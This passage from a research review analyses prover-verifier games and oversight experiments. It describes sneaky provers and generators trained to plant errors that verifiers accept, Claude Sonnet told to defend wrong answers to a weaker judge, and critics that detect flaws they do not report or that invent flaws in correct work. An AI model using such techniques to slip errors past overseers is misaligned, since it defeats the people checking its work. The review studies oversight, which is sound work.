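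But the test measures how much training an attack takes, and a longer or different attack might have worked. An attacker also counted as successful only if it gave wrong solutions to nearly every problem, or to more than 80% of them in the score-only attack. The test would therefore miss the selective sneaky prover described earlier, which gives a wrong solution only where the verifier will accept it.

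Another test used the helpful prover's own mistakes. For each problem, the researchers took equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. Drawing more solutions makes the test harder, because the verifier is more likely to overrate at least one wrong solution. Accuracy rose from round to round. However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so some of the improvement may have come from solutions that were easier to judge.

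The team also tried the game without roles. They rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score until its accuracy collapsed, added its solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process. This is closer to how companies usually train models on human approval, where a model is trained to get high scores from another model that predicts people's ratings. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit in the same way, but their resistance to the two role-based attacks rose only some of the time.

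### From many mistakes to one

Early sneaky solutions often contain several blatant errors. In one of the paper's sample problems, John takes three exams in a total of three hours. The first takes him 45 minutes and the second twice as long, and the question is how long the third took. A sneaky solution from round 0 adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. The right answer is 45. All three steps are wrong, so someone who checks only one of them still has a good chance of noticing a mistake.

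A solution from round 3 is much harder to fault. Tom and Jerry want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, but then gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, when it is 2.875. Everything after that follows. If they need 3.25 gallons, they must buy 4, which cost $200, so each pays $100. In fact 3 gallons are enough, and each should pay $75. The method is right, and so is every calculation except the division, which few people would do exactly in their heads. (A reader could still catch the error by noticing that 3 × 400 is more than 1,150.)

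Some flaws don't involve arithmetic. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two sneaky answers to the same question. In the question, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The answer from round 1 correctly makes Shawna 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. The answer from round 3 makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so that she is 15 and her father 75. All its multiplications are correct, so a checker that only repeated the arithmetic would pass it. The error is in how the answer turns the words into numbers, and a reader has to go back to the question to find it.

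To see whether this was a general trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. In the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, the portions' average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. GPT-4 could still find a flaw, but more of the surrounding text was sound.

The trend has exceptions. Another high-scoring solution from late in round 3 has to count the days from the start of November to the end of February. It states that November has 11 days, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and later divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67. Its high score shows that the verifier sometimes missed errors a person would notice.

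### What the raters saw

In the main human study, 75 raters judged solutions to GSM test problems, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from three sources: the prover before the game, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and a comparison model trained only to get the right answer. Solutions were randomly assigned, and each rater saw a balance of correct and wrong ones from each version of a model. Raters worked for at most four hours and were not told whether their judgements were right. The study collected 15,983 judgements, and the researchers excluded four raters who did no better than chance.

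The comparison model, trained without a verifier, wrote longer solutions over time because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still usually correct. Raters became slower and less accurate at judging them. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

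This model's reward depended only on its final answer, so its errors were not attempts to mislead, yet people found its solutions harder to judge. Their accuracy dropped most on problems the model could not reliably solve, which is where an overseer is most needed. An overseer can therefore get worse at judging a model's work even when the model is not rewarded for misleading anyone.

Some of this drop may come from length alone. The researchers told raters that they might not have time to read everything and should guess if necessary, and a longer solution leaves more unread after 45 seconds. Raters also had to judge the whole solution, while the training labels depended only on the final answer. If the researchers scored raters against those labels, they would have marked a rater wrong for rejecting garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

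The study also reports accuracy without separating incorrect solutions that raters accepted from correct ones they rejected. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on a balanced set, the false-acceptance rate may have risen from 10% to 30%, or it may have stayed at 10% while raters rejected more correct solutions. Unreadable solutions could plausibly cause either.

The helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent. Over the rounds, it solved more problems, and raters judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, people could judge them about as well as the starting model's, although the prover was considerably better at mathematics than that model. The researchers were surprised that training against a small model had also made solutions easier for people to judge.

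The study left out any problem on which a model's solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. Raters may therefore have judged somewhat different sets of problems from round to round as the prover improved.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and that of the model trained only for correctness at about 80%. OpenAI states that the helpful prover achieved half the improvement of the model trained only for correctness. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

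The name adapts an idea from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022). Leike, who also worked on the OpenAI experiment, defines a performance tax as the ability a model loses when it is made better aligned, or the extra computing power needed to recover that loss. If a model has to write two answers and keep the better one to catch up, the tax is 100%. Leike argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers would switch to a more capable but less aligned model. If so, developers would have strong reasons not to give up 20 percentage points of accuracy for legibility.

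Kim and Lee found a larger gap when they reproduced the method with small open models. Training for correctness raised accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, while the prover-verifier game raised it to only 22.3%, about a quarter of the improvement. But they changed the original method by giving the sneaky prover the right answer, rescaling the verifier's scores and using a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They also stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score. Their result is evidence that a tax exists, but not of how large it is.

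The prover works out the answer in the same text that it presents to the verifier, so pressure to write clearly also limits how it can reason. This may cause part of the tax, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may therefore be too pessimistic. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution, which later experiments have tried. They also could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

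A similar tension appeared later in much larger training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct answers and a required format, but with no constraint on the reasoning itself. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. The loss was much smaller than in OpenAI's experiment, but keeping to one language is a much weaker requirement than being easy to check.

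The 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported a lot of unreadable text from R1, but most of the effect disappeared when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test on a different company's servers in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. A model acting as judge gave an illegibility score of 7 or more to 20.3% of the responses from the original servers and to none from the new ones. The answers from the new servers were also more often correct. Both differences suggest that the first company had set the model up badly, so the original result is weak evidence that capable reasoning models generally write nonsense. The original paper's author largely accepted the criticism.

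Ability and legibility are also only loosely related across models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening portions of reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first. The study used only reasoning that had led to correct answers, so it measures how well a weaker model can follow sound reasoning but gives little evidence about whether it would notice an error.

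### Could people spot the sneaky solutions?

According to the OpenAI paper's abstract, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. This is probably the finding most relevant to human oversight of errors optimized to mislead, but it has the weakest support.

The reported decline in accuracy comes from a pilot study in which 10 raters had one minute to judge each solution. Over about a month, they judged the solutions in the order training produced them, starting with round 0. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because the raters may have learned or become tired along the way. Practice would tend to raise accuracy in later rounds and hide some of the sneaky prover's progress. Fatigue would lower accuracy and could produce the reported decline even if the solutions had not become harder to judge. Because the raters saw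 the solutions in training order, these effects can't be separated from a real change in the solutions.

Accuracy on the sneaky solutions declined but was also comparatively high. People who had a minute to read a school problem still caught many of the errors. The examples and GPT-4's ratings support the narrower claim that later sneaky solutions contained fewer flaws. It is reasonable to expect such flaws to be harder to find, but the pilot doesn't show how much harder they were for people to find. The researchers suggest using the sneaky prover to produce training material for models that criticize solutions.

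The pilot's other results have the same weakness. The pilot found no significant change in people's accuracy over three rounds of training on the verifier's score alone, and it is also the source of their judgements of solutions from training with an equal-sized verifier. The main study is much better evidence for what it covers, but it included no solutions from the sneaky prover.

The experiment therefore lets us compare people's judgements of the starting model, the helpful prover and the model trained for correctness. It also shows how much training an attacker needed to fool successive verifiers. It does not show how much more often people accept a sneaky error than an honest mistake. Comparing the main study with the pilot would not answer this, because the raters, time limits and order of presentation all differed.

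Some of even the helpful prover's wrong solutions may have survived training because they looked convincing, since the signed reward could favour a wrong solution with a slightly above-average score over a correct one with a low score, as with B and C in the table. The starting model is a better source of honest mistakes because it had never trained against a verifier. A direct test would mix its wrong solutions with the sneaky prover's wrong solutions to the same problems and with correct solutions, then show them in random order to the same raters under the same time limit.

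## Later prover-verifier experiments with deceptive provers

OpenAI's experiment left two problems open. Its helpful prover was less accurate because it was trained to be checkable, and its results did not show how much more often an overseer accepts a deliberate error than an honest mistake. Later experiments bear on both problems, though nearly all use models as overseers instead of people.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

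Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by using separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's rough working as a clear step-by-step solution, and a smaller verifier scores the result.

The translator plays two roles. In the faithful role, it earns a reward for keeping the solver's final answer and getting a high score. In the sneaky role, it sees the solver's working and the true answer, and earns a reward for a convincing solution that ends in a different answer. The verifier learns from both kinds of solution, as in the original game.

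This changes what completeness means. Kirchner and colleagues required the helpful prover to solve every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct. A system can then be perfectly checkable and still often wrong, as long as the verifier rejects the wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove an equilibrium theorem for this version too, again assuming that a perfect verifier is available.

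The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 grade-school math test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, compared with 22.3% for the paper's version of the original game. The paper notes that the prover in that game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, but the faithful prompt includes that answer and tells the translator to end with it, which makes the figure less impressive. The measure also ignores the reasoning. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful solution gives 42 for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky solution has the same two steps but answers 126. Someone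 who checked only whether each line followed from the one before would find more fault with the correct solution.

The faithful translator must also rewrite the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of the total. In the theoretical game, its reward is higher when the verifier accepts them, so both roles are rewarded for getting a wrong answer accepted. The training reward partly corrects for this by subtracting the score when a translation of a wrong answer scores above average. But a below-average score gets a flat 2-point penalty. Training compares four translations at a time and rescales their scores to unit variance, so none can be more than about 1.7 above average. The translator's penalty is therefore always smaller when it makes a wrong answer more convincing than average, which can turn the solver's honest mistake into an optimized error.

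How often this happens is unknown, because Kim and Lee report the verifier's average scores but not how many wrong answers it would accept. The sneaky translator needed more training steps in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier, both small and old even for early 2026. No people judged the solutions. The experiment is good evidence that a translator can preserve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the translations are easier for anyone to check.

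### Training a model to corrupt single steps

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a critic missed errors written by a model trained to deceive it. Both models started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The deceptive model, called the sneaky generator, takes a correct step from a mathematical solution and rewrites it with an error. The critic reads the problem and the solution so far, then judges the latest step.

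Another model, rather than a person, tests each altered step by repeatedly finishing the solution from the original step and from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error if that model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. When it does count as an error, the generator wins if the critic accepts the step, and the critic wins if it objects.

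The table gives the share of wrong steps that each version of the critic accepted. The last two rows use steps that people labelled as wrong in ordinary model solutions. PRM800K contains solutions to competition problems, and DeltaBench contains much longer reasoning from models such as R1.

| Source of the wrong steps | Critic before the game | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
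| Sneaky generator before the game | 20.6% | – | – |
| Sneaky generator after one round | 32.5% | 13.2% | – |
| PRM800K | 25.8% | 13.9% | 23.1% |
| DeltaBench | 36.0% | 50.7% | 47.2% |

One round of training raised the generator's success rate against the same critic from 20.6% to 32.5%. This increase is a fairly direct measure of how much more effective optimization makes planted errors. Retraining the critic then cut the rate to 13.2%, but the generator had trained only against the old critic, so the lower rate is little evidence of how the new critic would perform against a generator trained to mislead it.

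The comparison with ordinary errors is less clear. The original critic accepted 25.8% of ordinary errors in one collection and 36.0% in the other, so the trained errors were not obviously harder to catch. But the two kinds of error came from different problems, and the labelling method kept only alterations that ruined the rest of the solution, which may be easier to notice than small slips.

Training on deliberate errors also made the critic accept more honest mistakes on DeltaBench. Its average accuracy over correct and wrong steps still rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because it rejected fewer correct steps.

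In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a similar pair, a generator and a grader. The generator earns 1 point for a wrong step that the grader accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a correct step. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average of probabilities instead of a weighted one. The researchers then used the grader to guide other models as they solved problems. They report accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best rival grader, although a simple average of the scores they list gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

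The grader still repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to terms that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator struggled to produce this kind of error. If so, the grader and the generator shared a weakness that more rounds against the same generator would not have removed.

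### Random checks that no strategy can beat

Zhang and colleagues avoid depending on the opponent's skill. In their method, the verifier questions the prover over many rounds, but it counts a check towards acceptance only if that check has a known chance of exposing a false claim.

The conference organizer again has 20 requirements to check. In each round, the organizer draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant records and compares them with the originals. One failure ends the review. If the schedule has a single conflict, each check misses it with probability 0.95, so the schedule passes k checks with probability 0.95^k. That is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59.

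The acceptance rule expresses this as a running score M, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies M by 1/0.95, and a failed check sets it to 0. The organizer accepts when M reaches 20, which takes 59 passes. This threshold is fixed in advance to keep the risk below one in 20.

Suppose the schedule has a conflict. Whatever the model has said so far, the next check passes with probability at most 0.95, so the expected value of the score M after that check is at most 0.95 × M/0.95 = M. The average score therefore never exceeds its starting value of 1. If the score stops changing once it reaches 20, it gets there with probability at most 1/20, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. The model can lie, plan ahead and adapt to every question, but it cannot change the schedule or the records, and it doesn't know which requirement will come next. The bound no longer holds if the organizer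 lowers the threshold after hearing a persuasive answer.

The method also lets the organizer follow up on something suspicious, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check. If that chance is one half, each round is guaranteed only a 2.5% chance of catching a conflict, and the number of passes needed rises from 59 to 119.

In this example, the organizer would do better to check all 20 requirements once. Random checks save work only when a small check can expose an error anywhere in a large object. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking whether C is the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B. The verifier draws a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the comparison fails at least half the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong C after five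 independent tests is at most about 3%.

Human mistakes also do more harm in such a long review. The threshold requires 60 passes, so if the organizer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a schedule with no conflicts may pass all 60 only 30% of the time (0.98^60).

### Defending wrong answers on purpose

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) also tests deceptive provers, but in a looser exchange without these random checks. A prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its choice with three to five short claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. The verifier relies on its own judgement, so the guarantee does not apply.

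The prover was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They discussed the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test in biology, chemistry and physics. In the deceptive runs, Sonnet was given the correct answer and told to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should maintain a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307).

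In the ordinary runs of Sedoc and colleagues, Sonnet defended the answer it had chosen itself. Haiku accepted 108 answers without revision, and 7 of these (6.5%) were wrong. This rate is a share of accepted answers, so it depends partly on how often Sonnet was right, whereas the false-acceptance rate of 6.1% (12 out of 198) is a share of wrong answers. Sonnet's first answer was wrong on 47 questions in the ordinary runs, so the comparable false-acceptance rate there is 7 out of 47.

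| Sonnet as prover, Haiku as verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 7 of 47 | 14.9% |
| Told to defend a wrong answer | 12 of 198 | 6.1% |
| Also told about the verifier and to defend convincingly | 18 of 198 | 9.1% |

Haiku therefore accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate errors. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. Those 47 questions were hard for Sonnet and may well have been hard for Haiku too. The deceptive runs covered all 198 questions, including many on which Haiku could probably identify the option as wrong. A fairer test would compare the two kinds of error on the same 47 questions.

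The ordinary rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only 47 wrong answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 28%. Another set of results from Sedoc and colleagues for the same two models looks much worse. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were right. Since Sonnet's overall accuracy was 76.8%, Haiku must have accepted about 24 of the 46 wrong answers, or 52%.

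On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25.0% of the right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. The deceptive runs used only GPQA Diamond, so the 6% and 9% rates come from questions that Haiku had some ability to judge.

Testing two prompts also does not establish soundness, which would require a limit on how often any possible strategy could succeed. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does, and their figures suggest that a more flexible prover would do better. The two prompts succeeded on 12 and 18 questions. Given those totals, the reported p-value implies that both succeeded on only 3 questions and exactly one succeeded on 24. A prover that could try both prompts and submit whichever defence passed would therefore have succeeded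 on 27 questions, or 13.6%.

Neither prompt let Sonnet retry, learn from Haiku's verdicts or choose when to lie. Training could also help a prover mislead a verifier, as it helped the sneaky generator of Chen and colleagues. Even if Haiku had rejected all 198 wrong answers, the result would have given an upper bound of about 1.5% on that one prompt's success rate on similar questions, and no bound for any other prompt.

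## Errors planted in summaries, code and explanations

Sedoc and colleagues tested honest mistakes and deliberate errors on different sets of questions. Other researchers have planted errors in otherwise sound work and shown the same overseers ordinary mistakes on the same task. They know where each planted error is, so they can tell whether an overseer found it or objected to something else.

### Misleading summaries

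In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid people to read a story or article and summarize what it contained on a particular topic. The same writers also produced deliberately misleading summaries. The researchers told them to plant a severe flaw that would take a reader a long time to establish, such as a claim that contradicts an obscure part of the text or the omission of an important detail that is easy to overlook. The writers then recorded what they had planted, usually one flaw per summary.

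Other paid labelers from the same pool listed the flaws in honest summaries, misleading summaries and summaries by a language model, with no time limit. In half the cases, they also saw up to eight criticisms by the same model. The writer of each misleading summary then checked whether the labelers had found the planted flaw.

| What labelers found | Unaided | With the model's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
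| The planted flaw in a misleading summary | 27% | 45% |
| Any flaw in a model's summary | 54% | 78% |

These rows measure different things. Any criticism of a model's summary counted as finding a flaw, even if it was minor or mistaken, but a labeler reading a deliberately misleading summary had to find the planted flaw. Nobody knew how many flaws the model's summaries contained. Labelers with unlimited time missed almost three quarters of the planted flaws, but the figures don't show that these were twice as hard to find as the flaws in the model's summaries.

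The model's criticisms helped labelers with both kinds of summary. The model had learned to criticize from people's comments on ordinary model-written answers, so the skill carried over to errors that people had planted. But labelers still missed more than half of the planted errors.

A model may also recognize a bad summary without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using the model to choose the better of two summaries. One used the model's estimate of whether each summary had a flaw, and the other used people's ratings of how severe the flaws in its written criticisms were. The model's estimates picked better summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. A critic like this would sometimes fail to tell an overseer about a flaw that it had, in some sense, detected.

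### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did something similar with programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors added subtle bugs to the programs, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran a model critic on each bug three times, and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. This filter is fairly weak, because a critic that catches a bug 90% of the time will still miss it at least once in three tries 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Even so, the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and models to find.

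The team trained a critic called CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, mostly on these planted bugs. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed the programs. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors comparing reviews of these programs preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time.

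The planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones, and people found them harder to catch. But every natural bug in the collection was one that a person had already noticed, so the comparison does not show that planted bugs were harder to catch than natural bugs in general.

CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its basic version could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, though a search procedure that produced longer reviews made up for this. Chen and colleagues' critic had a similar problem with long solutions. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs instead of paying people to do it, in the hope that the errors will be closer to those that models naturally make. OpenAI's sneaky prover is one source of model-planted errors in mathematics.

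The critic's comments did not significantly help contractors with some natural errors. For difficult programming-contest problems, the researchers sampled ChatGPT many times to get one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions but only one critique of each.

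CriticGPT found errors in work that people had already approved. The team ran it on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without any critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Part of this difference may come from which answers CriticGPT flagged, rather than from the content of its critiques.

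### Current models on planted and natural bugs

Current models catch nearly all planted bugs in short programs. In Farrag (2026), *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models reviewed short Python and Java functions. They accepted 1.0% of the buggy functions when asked only for a verdict, and 0.8% when also asked to explain and fix the problem. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted change.

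The most direct comparison of planted errors with honest mistakes comes from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a test that uses Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each of its 42 designs had a correct version, a version that a code-writing model got wrong, and a version in which a program changed a single operator. Twelve models reviewed the versions one at a time, without running the code. They accepted the honest mistakes in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted errors in 9 of 504 (1.8%), so honest mistakes were accepted about three times as often.

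The 504 verdicts cover only 42 designs, so a few very hard bugs could account for much of the difference. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, which accounted for about half of all missed bugs on the full set of 114 designs. Still, ten of the twelve models missed more honest mistakes than planted errors.

McAleese and colleagues found the opposite, and differences in how the bugs were chosen probably explain much of the conflict. Mahmud identified honest mistakes by simulating the designs, so they include some that a human reader might never have noticed. Mahmud's planted errors came from an automatic procedure that did nothing to hide them, whereas OpenAI's contractors tried to make theirs subtle.

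Reviewers do worse on larger pieces of software. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review real code changes from open-source projects. People had already found bugs in these changes. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, but only 64.2% of those that got past review and were found later. Ordinary review may therefore leave behind errors that a second, different overseer is also more likely to miss, even when nobody has tried to hide them. The two groups of bugs came from different changes, though, and may have differed in other ways.

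Planted errors can also be hard to find in long documents. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to plant 713 errors in peer-reviewed machine-learning papers. Each error undermined one of its paper's main claims. GPT-5, the most successful reviewer, located 19.2% of the errors with three guesses and 39.1% with ten. Newer models may well do better.

| Type of error | Overseer | Share missed |
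|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs in short programs (Farrag) | Six models, asked for a verdict | 1.0% |
| Planted operator changes in chip designs (Mahmud) | Twelve models, asked for a verdict | 1.8% |
| Honest mistakes in the same designs (Mahmud) | Twelve models, asked for a verdict | 5.6% |
| Natural bugs in real software changes (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5, five comments | 28.1% |
| Planted errors in research papers (Xi and colleagues) | GPT-5, ten guesses | 60.9% |

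The last two tasks are stricter because the overseer had to identify the particular error, not just reject the work. But the amount of material probably also affects whether the overseer catches an error, perhaps more than whether someone planted it. The 1% figure for short functions is a poor guide to how often a planted error would survive in a large project.

### Why planted errors can be easier or harder to find

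Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out because it alters one visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code it generated to look right. *PROBE* (2026), a test in which agents searched whole software projects for bugs, offers some support. The agents found at most 20.8% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. The bugs they found were more often local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison, while the maintainers' fixes more often dealt with inputs that the software did not handle fully. Changing one operator in a correct program produces the kind of local fault that agents are good at finding.

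A reviewer may also be prone to the same honest mistakes as the model it reviews. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), this reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in the model's own code. Shared misconceptions could explain this, though the bugs in the human-written code may have been easier to find.

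Style can reveal a planted error. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of security flaws that a model inserted into existing code, warns that reviewers might rely on sudden changes in style. McAleese and colleagues looked for such clues by training classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. Small classifiers did poorly, so there was no trivial clue. Larger ones did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs themselves rather than differences in style.

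People who plant errors can also misjudge how obvious the errors are, since they know where to look. OpenAI's contractors produced subtler bugs when they had to test the bugs against a critic, which suggests their own judgement was not enough.

Whoever plants an error can choose how many errors to include and where to put them. A model attempting a task that is too hard for it may make several mistakes in one answer. If an overseer has an independent 50% chance of noticing each of three mistakes, they will notice at least one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single planted error. That error can go in a section that few people read closely, or in a line that looks wrong only to someone who knows another file. Yang and colleagues found that agents were worse at catching bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of a project. They also saw agents trust misleading code comments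 and misleading descriptions of what a change did, and someone planting a bug could write such a description on purpose.

### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

A planted error can also be an entire argument. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) asked four models, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, whether proposed answers to exam questions were correct. They then asked again with an explanation that always argued for the wrong verdict. When the proposed answer was wrong, they told the model writing the explanation that someone had already proved the answer correct, so the model did not have to intend any deception.

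GPT-3.5 judged nearly 70% of the answers correctly on its own, but only about 20% after reading these explanations. Guessing would have scored 50%. Always believing the explanations would have scored zero, so GPT-3.5 believed most of them. More capable models were slightly harder to mislead. A bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect was often enough to mislead the smallest Llama model, while GPT-3.5 was much less likely to accept a claim without reasons.

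More capable models were no better at misleading others. GPT-3.5 was the least effective, partly because it declined to defend the wrong verdict in 15.8% of a sample of cases, compared with about 5% for the Llama models.

Heitkoetter and colleagues did not test explanations from honestly mistaken models, so the study cannot show whether an assigned defence is more persuasive than a sincere one. The reader also could not ask questions or hear the other side, as a judge can in consultancy or debate. The models in the study are now very old, and newer ones seem much harder to fool, judging by how rarely Haiku accepted the wrong answers Sonnet was told to defend.

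Some falsehoods may go unchallenged because they supply something the reader needs. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added made-up premises to school mathematics problems. One problem mentioned no prices, but its question asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio". The model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the added premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The problem supported neither premise, but the second made a calculation possible.

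Four small and mid-sized models called the question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when given a usable premise. However, the premises were only unsupported, not shown to be false. Nobody had told the models to reject information in the question, so they could reasonably accept the premise and answer $42. The main experiment is therefore weak evidence that models fail to check facts.

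A smaller test used values that were actually wrong. Madiraju either deleted or altered one number in a worked solution and had a model continue from there. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% of the time after an alteration. It objected to only 34% of the altered numbers, even though it could have checked them against the problem. The model had to work out a missing number before continuing, but it could use a wrong one without checking it. The test used only one small model.

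Madiraju's prediction failed when models judged someone else's finished solution, which is the more relevant case for oversight. The largest judge rejected 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of intact ones. It therefore still accepted about 70% of the solutions with invented facts. The three smaller judges treated the two flaws almost identically. The judges had to decide only whether the answer followed, so accepting a solution with an easily inferred step missing is defensible. Madiraju's results give some reason to think that a usable falsehood can mislead a model that is solving a problem, but not that judges generally notice gaps more readily than falsehoods.

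### Flaws that are not there

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to catch a planted one, but also more likely to report problems that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, but they still reported more imaginary bugs than contractors working without it.

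In the summary experiment, the writers of the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid, and 71% of those made with the model's help. Because labelers made more criticisms with help, the number of invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The twelve models Mahmud tested as reviewers rejected between 2% and 59% of correct chip designs, often because they misapplied a rule of the design language or invented a requirement. A reviewer that rejects most work will catch most planted errors without understanding them. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. Asking for the reason before the verdict helped some weaker models a lot, raising GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 70% to 86%.

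Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real. Farrag investigated the rejected programs and eventually found defects in 79 that the study had counted as correct. With corrected labels, the rate of false rejection for reviews with an explanation and a fix fell from 16.0% to 5.9%. (The true rate may be slightly higher, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.)

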